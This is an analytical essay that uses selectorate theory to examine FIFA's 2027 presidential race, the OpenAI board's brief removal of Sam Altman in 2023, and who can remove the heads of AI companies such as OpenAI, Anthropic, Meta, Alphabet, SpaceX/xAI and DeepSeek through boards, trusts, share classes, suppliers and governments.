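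The revolt may stem from a conflict between short-term and long-term interests. *Machtkampf in der Fifa* (Kopp, 2026) describes the sale as bringing in a great deal of money at first but being rather cheap in the long run. The associations will depend on World Cup income for decades, while Infantino can stay only until 2031, because FIFA allows him three terms on top of his first three years. The extra cash would therefore have come while he could spend it, and much of the cost after he had left.

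Infantino's opponents could have moved faster by demanding an extraordinary congress, which must meet within three months if a fifth of the associations (43) request it. Europe alone has 55. They would still have needed a majority to remove him, and some opponents of the investment plan did not oppose him. The Asian confederation reaffirmed its support for him in October. Just before the council met on October 15, the associations learned of record payments. At the meeting, Infantino apologized for "mistakes" over the plan but did not give the details his critics wanted, according to PBS News' *Infantino apologizes to FIFA Council for World Cup furor* (2026).

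The timing looks like a leader paying more to win back his coalition, as the theory predicts an endangered leader will. But FIFA had announced higher spending in April, before the crisis began, so the timing isn't proof.

Three people submitted candidacies for the FIFA presidency by the November deadline: Infantino; Philippe Diallo, president of the French federation; and Kohzo Tashima, a former president of the Japanese association (Gallagher, *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*, 2026). FIFA's electoral committee must still decide whom to admit and notify the associations by 18 February 2027. The vote is due in Rabat, Morocco, on 18 March.

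The winning total of 106 given in the Express Tribune's *France's Diallo claims to have support outside Europe for FIFA election bid* (2026) applies only when no more than two candidates are left. With three, a candidate needs two-thirds of the associations present to win on the first ballot, or 141 if all of them attend. Later ballots eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes until two remain. In 2016, no candidate came close to two-thirds of the 207 voters on the first ballot, and Infantino won on the second with 115.

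All ten South American associations have endorsed Infantino, according to Gallagher's *CONMEBOL unanimously backs Infantino re-election bid* (2026). If every Asian association except Japan followed its confederation's endorsement of him, he would have 55 votes. Diallo would also have 55 if all of Europe voted for him. Africa, Oceania, and North and Central America, which have 100 votes between them, would then decide the election. The actual votes could differ, because the associations vote in secret and Tashima is running even though his own confederation endorsed Infantino.

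Both leading candidates now offer the associations the same money. FIFA has promised to raise the four-year minimum from just over $8 million to $25 million per association, and Diallo has pledged to keep that amount, as Gallagher reports in *Diallo sets out funding and governance challenge to Infantino* (2026). The new minimum would total almost $5.3 billion for 211 associations, more than the $4.6 billion the programme has provided since Infantino took office in 2016.

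A challenger who promises a minimum payment to every association is also easier to believe, because he isn't offering any of them a special place that he could later give to someone else. Havelange unseated FIFA's president in 1974 with a similar promise to spread the organization's wealth.

Diallo also wants to give associations extra money according to their needs, which might mean stadiums in Africa and transport in Oceania. That could make the grants more useful, but a president who controls how those needs are judged can use the money to reward his supporters. Diallo's promise of stronger oversight is therefore at least as important as the $25 million.

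## OpenAI, November 2023: the board had the votes and lost

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, by four votes to none. It announced the decision on a Friday and gave him his job back the following Tuesday night. In between, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them, though neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. This was the reverse of what happened at FIFA, where Sepp Blatter agreed to give up the presidency within days of winning a vote.

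Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury ruled for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the verdict covered Musk's claims, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Some witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, valued his stake at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

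### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed far more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them to investors, whose profits were capped at up to 100 times their investment. Most of the staff moved to the subsidiaries and also received equity. The nonprofit's board kept control of the nonprofit and its subsidiaries.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors. At OpenAI, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, adds that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. OpenAI simplified its structure in October 2025 but kept the nonprofit in control, as Taylor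 announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on OpenAI's board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights". Its contract gave it the right to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. These decisions apparently did not include the choice of chief executive.

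The six board members were therefore the whole selectorate, and Altman was one of them. The others were Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Removing Altman took four votes. He had his own and presumably Brockman's, so he needed one more to block his removal.

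Altman had been safer before the board shrank. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. Carly Fiorina's board at HP also shrank, but the directors who left there owed her nothing, while Altman lost friends he had not yet replaced.

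### Five days

The four directors told almost nobody what they were planning. The three independent directors asked Sutskever for a memo, and he sent them 52 pages, in a disappearing email, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

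On Thursday 16 November, the four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that night. At noon on Friday they told Altman and published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

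The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers left the same day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team studying the risks of AI; and Szymon Sidor.

By Saturday, Altman was discussing a return with some of the directors. That evening, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary where he and his team could work. Over the weekend, the directors also talked to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but Toner considered it worth discussing "among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

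On Sunday, the directors replaced Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The number of signatures later passed 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

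On Tuesday, the two sides agreed on a board of three. D'Angelo stayed, and former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

The old directors' defeat was only partial. One of them remained on the board, Altman did not immediately return to it, and the new directors were to oversee an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disliked the arrangement because Summers would decide Altman's future, and he thought Summers was too unpredictable. Any two of the three directors could have dismissed Altman again.

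### Votes, threats and stakes

| Group | Formal control | Hold-up power | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors who voted | Four of six votes, then all of them | None over the staff or Microsoft | The nonprofit's mission; Sutskever also held equity |
| Altman and Brockman | Two votes, then none | Could take staff to a rival | Their jobs; Brockman also held equity |
| About 770 staff | None | Could stop the company's work by leaving together | Pay, equity and a coming sale of shares |
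| Microsoft | No vote on the chief executive | Computing power, money, and jobs for the staff | $13 billion, and products built on OpenAI's models |
| Other investors | None | Could pull out of the share sale | A capped share of the profits |

Altman returned as chief executive even though his opponents on the board had a majority throughout. They outnumbered him and Brockman four to two before they acted, and held all four remaining seats after removing them from the board. When Sutskever changed sides on Monday, they still had a majority of three to one. The votes mattered formally until the end, since Taylor testified that the outgoing board appointed the new one.

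The directors broke Altman's coalition on Thursday, but they never found a successor who could build a new one. Murati and Shear each had the directors' votes, which were all the rules required, but the staff weren't willing to work without Altman, and Murati didn't want to either.

Selectorate theory can explain this by counting the staff as part of the coalition, but a theory that adds people to the coalition after they turn out to matter will fit any outcome. A more useful test is to ask beforehand who could leave, who would hire them and how long it would take to replace them. There were warning signs at OpenAI, where researchers had plenty of other potential employers and were about to sell shares. But Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

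The directors needed four votes to remove Altman and had only four available. One change of mind would have saved him, so they kept the plan secret. As a result, they could not find out how the staff would react or win over the senior people they would need on Friday afternoon.

The theory does little to explain why the directors acted. No rival had promised them anything, and Sutskever risked a large shareholding, although he testified that he was not worried about losing it.

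### Why the staff signed

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation, and it best fits the first people to resign, who left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. The two men may have encouraged this. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of them phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

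The staff also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a company valuation of more than $80 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI’s core team* estimated that key employees' units would be worth at least $10 million. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out and considered valuing the equity at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's.

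Microsoft calculated that absorbing the team, including matching their pay and unvested equity, would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though the amounts must have differed enormously between senior researchers and recent hires.

The dismissal had already put the staff's equity in danger. Unlike staying quietly under Shear, signing gave employees reason to hope that Altman would come back and the sale would go ahead, or that Microsoft would make up the loss.

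*Amoral Drift* calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders", because their equity gives them a shareholder's interest in profit and they can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's founders designed the board to resist investors, and it did. But they gave equity to people the company could not operate without, and gave the votes to directors with no duty to raise its value. The staff could not protect their shares by voting, so they threatened to leave.

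Some employees also felt pressured to sign, and most did not want to join Microsoft, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. With nine-tenths of the company on the list, a missing name would have been easy to notice. In the same Business Insider report, as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, a former employee described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. These accounts are few, anonymous and second-hand, so they show that such motives existed but not how common they were.

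Money probably explains better than loyalty why more than 90% of employees signed the letter. Equity was a normal part of pay at OpenAI, while it would be odd for that large a share of any company to be devoted to its chief executive. The signatures aren't enough to establish the motive, because signing required little sacrifice. Resigning was a greater sacrifice and so a stronger sign of commitment, but only a handful of people are known to have done it.

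The directors had reason to worry even if most of the letter's signatories were bluffing. If only one in five meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 140 people at once, and the directors had no way of knowing which ones.

### The directors' account

The directors have since explained their reasons under oath. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Toner described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman told the court that he believes he is honest and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

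A pattern of many small incidents is hard to explain in a short announcement, and the directors' statement gave no examples. They would not give Altman any either. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from them and called the episode "amateur city" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

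Sutskever partly agrees. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had relied on Murati for several of the memo's accusations without checking them, and he had not thought to speak to the other people the memo named. Toner acknowledged that the directors never heard Altman's or Brockman's side.

Toner puts some of the blame on Murati. She says Murati's complaints were a significant factor in the decision to remove Altman, but Murati would not tell her own team so and wanted the board to legitimize the decision before she would back it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, and did not realize that "she was the wind". Murati says her concerns were entirely about management and that she had wanted Altman to lead better. In both accounts, the directors wrongly took her complaints as a sign that she would support them. They chose her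 as Altman's replacement and gave her less than 24 hours' notice.

A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and some of the senior researchers on the directors' side, and the letter would have carried less weight without them. The explanation would have helped much less with the share sale, because investors were worried about losing Altman and his team whatever the reason for his dismissal.

### Microsoft's offer

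Employees were leaving and directors were talking to Altman before Nadella made any public offer, so Microsoft did not start the revolt, but it may well have decided the outcome. On Sunday night, two days before the directors gave in, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send them the staff's letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep Altman away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI aims to build.

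Murati was reporting other people's views in the middle of a crisis, but a remark of Toner's supports her. OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Threatening to destroy a company does not work on a director who would rather see it gone than badly led. It worked on Sutskever, who could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right but did not think these were among them. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that he told the court he changed sides because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

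Microsoft's offer also undermined Toner's position. If the staff had scattered, the work would at least have slowed down, but at Microsoft the same people would go on building the same technology under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it also made the threat to leave more believable, which gave Altman more leverage. The effect of the offer is hard to separate from that of the letter, since the letter threatened a move to Microsoft.

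The offer was believable partly because Microsoft needed the team for its own products. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors. Marc Benioff, the head of the rival software company Salesforce, publicly promised to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

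Microsoft also influenced who would hold the votes afterwards. When Altman's side asked about possible directors, Nadella objected to two of them, the former Google executive Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella testified that the directors could have ignored him, GeekWire reported. Formally they could have, but Microsoft was by then offering to hire their staff, which left them in a poor position to do so.

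### How irreplaceable were the staff?

*Amoral Drift* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force". It infers that the employees were irreplaceable from the booming market for AI developers, not from evidence about particular jobs at OpenAI. It also acknowledges that the directors' reasoning is a matter of speculation.

OpenAI could have replaced most of the 770 people individually. The directors held out for four more days after Brockman and three senior researchers left on Friday. But the company could not replace hundreds of people within a week, while investors were pulling out and customers were wondering whether the service would survive. With a year to recruit and its models and code intact, it might have rebuilt much of the team, but by then much of what the directors were protecting would have gone to Microsoft.

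Microsoft could also have threatened to cut off OpenAI's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that this would effectively paralyse the company's work. But the messages that GeekWire describes from those days are about jobs and board seats, not servers. Microsoft's power in this crisis depended largely on the staff's power, because its offer to hire them threatened the board only if the board could not manage without them. If the directors could have kept the research going with a few dozen loyal employees, or with AI agents, they could have let the others leave, as long as Microsoft kept supplying the computing power.

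## Who can remove the head of an AI company, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove the chief executive but little other power. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public under even more unusual ones. At both companies, a body that exists to protect a mission chooses most or all of the directors. At most other leading developers, the founders hold a majority of the votes.

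The table shows formal control as of December 2026, though some of the percentages are older. Those for Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) come from their 2025 proxy statements. The SpaceX figure is from before SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The figure for the Chinese developer DeepSeek is from 2024.

| Company | Leader | Who can dismiss him | Smallest group able to do it | Votes or equity |
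|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | A majority of the foundation's directors, probably five people | The foundation appoints every director and has 26% of the equity |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board | Four of seven directors, or three trustees willing to replace directors | A trust elects four directors; the co-founders have 50.1% of general votes |
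| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | The board, which the two founders can replace | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Slightly over 50% of votes between them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace | Nobody against his will | About 61% of votes |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | The board, which he can replace | Nobody against his will | About 79% of votes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | The owners | Nobody against his will | About 84% of the equity |

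### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit above it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the equity, slightly more than the foundation, but had no right to appoint anyone.

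The commercial board can dismiss Altman, and the foundation can replace that board if it refuses. Many of the same people sit on both boards, so in practice these are not separate checks. The foundation had eight directors at the end of 2025, including Altman, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left, five of the nine directors could remove Altman, and he needs the support of four colleagues to keep his job, up from two in 2023. Under selectorate theory, this makes his job somewhat less secure than it was, though the foundation's directors still choose their own successors, as the International Olympic Committee's members do.

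The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing the restructuring. Delaware's conditions required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The California memorandum lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano also has no vote on the commercial board, but he attends its meetings as an observer.

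The committee can stop a product, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee therefore has to overrule that decision when the product is ready and customers are waiting.

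Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the money. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring took effect. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have given away.

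### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
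| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of the general votes however many of their other shares the co-founders sell and however many new shares Anthropic issues. Founders who hold a majority through ordinary multi-class shares can lose it in either way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company,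 into a charitable fund. These figures imply that the seven co-founders own roughly 10% of Anthropic and will own about 2% once they have kept their pledges, but will still have 50.1% of the general votes.

No single founder has that power, because four of the seven must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, the share's vote follows the split of the Class A votes, so the public's votes could matter only in a deadlock. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Amodei also has irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities, which might help him in that case. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

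The founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, using a single share that has no expiry date. The trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect each other. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He serves with Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

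Dismissing Amodei takes four of Anthropic's seven directors. He has his own vote, and he can probably count on his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and on the third director whom the founders elect. To keep his job, he would then need one of the trust's four directors. Altman was in much the same position before his dismissal, with two likely votes and in need of a third. But Anthropic's trustees can remove a trust director who sides with the chief executive. If they decide by simple majority, three trustees could keep replacing directors until four were willing to dismiss him.

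Vacant seats make it harder to remove an incumbent. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found his seat still vacant in early October. That left three trust directors and three others, so a vote to dismiss Amodei that split along those lines would have tied. The chief executive breaks ties on Anthropic's board except where he has a conflict of interest, and a vote on his own job would surely be one. The vacancy on the trust has a similar effect, because two of the four trustees can block a majority, whereas it would take three if all five seats were filled.

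Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This gives staff a formal vote that bears on who controls the board. OpenAI's employees never had one, and had to threaten to wreck the company to get their chief executive back. If Anthropic's trustees dismissed Amodei and the staff reacted in the same way, the founders and employees might be able to reverse the decision by voting.

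However, an employee who joins a competitor loses her Class E shares and therefore her vote at Anthropic.

### Founders who hold the votes themselves

Meta is the simplest case. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and with about 61% of the votes he can replace any director who turns against him. He would also keep his majority after a good deal of dilution. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was considering a record $95 billion sale of new shares. Even if the sale increased the number of shares by a tenth, and each new share carried one vote, he would still hold about 58% of the votes.

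Musk has an even larger voting margin. SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. If they had also received a fifth of the votes, and none of those had gone to Musk, who was xAI's largest owner, his share of the votes would have fallen from 79% to 63%. At both companies the leader's formal coalition consists of himself, so selectorate theory has little left to explain.

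Pichai is Alphabet's hired chief executive, and neither founder, Page or Brin, has a majority of the votes alone. If the founders agree, they can replace the board and through it Pichai. If they disagree, each needs about half of the other shareholders' votes to prevail. The loyalty norm gives Pichai no protection, and the founders are among the richest people in the world, so board fees and perquisites would not matter to them. He can please them only through the share price or by running the company as they would like. The head of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, is in a weaker position than Pichai, who can dismiss him without a vote.

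Investors do not seem to mind having so little say. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, and investors who want the shares accept the terms.

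### Supporters who cannot be paid

Selectorate theory predicts that a leader with a coalition of three or five people will reward them with private goods. This prediction fits Anthropic's trustees poorly. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. Amodei cannot offer them stock, and they gain nothing from a rise in the share price.

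The 2004 model can accommodate such people, with a striking result. In its notation, v(m) is what a supporter gets when the leader spends m, u(m) is what an outsider gets, and R is everything the leader has to spend. If supporters can receive only public goods, they get exactly what outsiders get, so v and u are the same. The condition for their staying with the leader then shrinks to

u(m) ≥ u(R)

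which holds only if m equals R. The leader has to spend everything on public goods and can keep nothing back. The loyalty norm has vanished, because a supporter who would be no worse off outside the next coalition has no reason to fear a new leader. The size of the selectorate no longer matters either. On paper, a few trustees who cannot be paid are more demanding supporters than a hundred who can.

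But the model also assumes that a capable rival appears in every round and that supporters compare the two offers. Real trustees would have to find the rival themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. A trustee who gains nothing from a better leader has nothing to gain by looking for one. Shah and Fontaine both run other organizations, and neither loses money if he knows less about Anthropic than its staff do.

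It is also unclear what the public good is. Shareholders can check dividends and a share price, but Anthropic says its charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term good of humanity. One trustee might think this requires delaying a powerful model, while another might think delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. A chief executive can easily argue to such a coalition that he is already providing what it wants.

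### Whether they are independent

The best argument for the trust's independence is its turnover. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a report that Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Of those five, only Shah remains, and the trustees now elect new members. None of the other current trustees owes their seat directly to Amodei, unlike many of the "independent" directors that Coles and colleagues studied, who owed theirs to the chief executive.

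The trust can also elect or remove directors without the agreement of management or the founders. loops found that Anthropic's charter gives the trust advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Before the listing, the charter did not allow anyone to convert the trust's special shares into ordinary ones without the trust's consent.

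A trustee can still receive private goods later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. But a rule against holding equity does little to keep trustees disinterested if the people they are supposed to watch can then hire them straight into senior jobs.

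*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that one-year terms may leave trustees no time to become loyal to management. But it also cites research finding that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", and doubts that trustees who serve so briefly will feel that way. The same research finds that it helps to keep a foundation's directors separate from the company's managers. OpenAI has the opposite combination, because its foundation has a large stake to look after but mostly the same directors as the company.

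Enforcement is another weak point. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the Class T shares as the foundation of the trust and says that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue lax ones who let it do something unsafe and profitable. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can step in on the public's behalf, which is an advantage if they are willing to do so.

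Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement until it filed for its listing. In 2024 the main evidence of how anyone could override the trust was a remark by the same lawyers that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued on this basis that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The present rules partly address that objection, because outside investors are now too weak to overrule anyone. The founders and employees are strong enough to do so, and they are much more likely than a pension fund to support a dismissed chief executive.

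The trust has never publicly dismissed a director or forced a change of policy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it can act only through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. It is also unclear whether those directors have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a release. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

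Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from a usual safeguard, the requirement to have an independent committee nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Her influence there should matter mostly for the three seats that the founders already control, but she will also help oversee the company's governance.

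The trust will probably matter more as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. No outside investor could then replace the elected directors all at once, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point, but thinks its members look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

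### Suppliers and investors

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, but their Class N shares carry no votes on ordinary matters. The shares become voting Class A shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. Ordinary investors have little more influence. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Their contracts give them other ways to influence the company. The exhibits that Rijo examined include these terms:

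- Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.
- Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity, and its stake cannot exceed 12%.
- The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for the lease of its chips. The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

Under such terms, displeasing a supplier costs money. If all $42 billion of the Broadcom notes carried the higher rate, Anthropic would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest each year. That would hurt, but it would not bring down a chief executive whose company had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Google's revenue targets probably have more effect on how Amodei runs the company, because missing them would cost the company money it has already planned to spend. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly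 $800 billion on computing power, so it has much less than $131 billion to spare.

In selectorate terms, the suppliers affect R, the resources the leader can spend, but have no say over who spends them. To remove a leader, they would have to make their support depend on who holds the job, as Microsoft did when it offered to hire Altman's team. An investor that cut off Anthropic's servers would lose one of its largest customers and destroy its own wealth, since a 12% stake would be worth $180 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported in October. Google also competes with Anthropic and would gain something from its collapse, so a threat from Google is more believable than one from Amazon.

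A supplier has less power over an AI company that can switch to another. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In the agreement that accompanied its restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Having several suppliers protects a company only partly, because they use different chips and moving a large training run from one kind to another takes time. Spare capacity on this scale is also scarce, so a company that loses one supplier cannot count on the others having room.

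### Governments

A government can force an AI company to withdraw its models, which no supplier would dare to do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called only for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

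The founders' 50.1%, the trust's four directors and the employees' special shares were irrelevant to the government's action. Government officials did not need hundreds of people to act together, as OpenAI's staff did, and they gave up no pay or equity by acting. The government's hold-up power also lasts longer than that of staff or suppliers, because Anthropic can train new engineers and find new chips but cannot replace the American government.

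For 19 days the order changed what Anthropic could sell. It did not change who ran the company, and there is no sign that the government wanted it to. At the end of September Amodei attended a White House press briefing with President Trump and Zuckerberg. Still, a government that can withdraw a company's main products could presumably demand a new chief executive in return for restoring them. A board that owed its duties to shareholders, or even to humanity, would find this hard to refuse.

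The Chinese government has weakened a founder who held most of the votes in his company. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares in November 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, and his voting power fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Likewise, Liang's 84% of DeepSeek protects him from other owners but hardly at all from the state.

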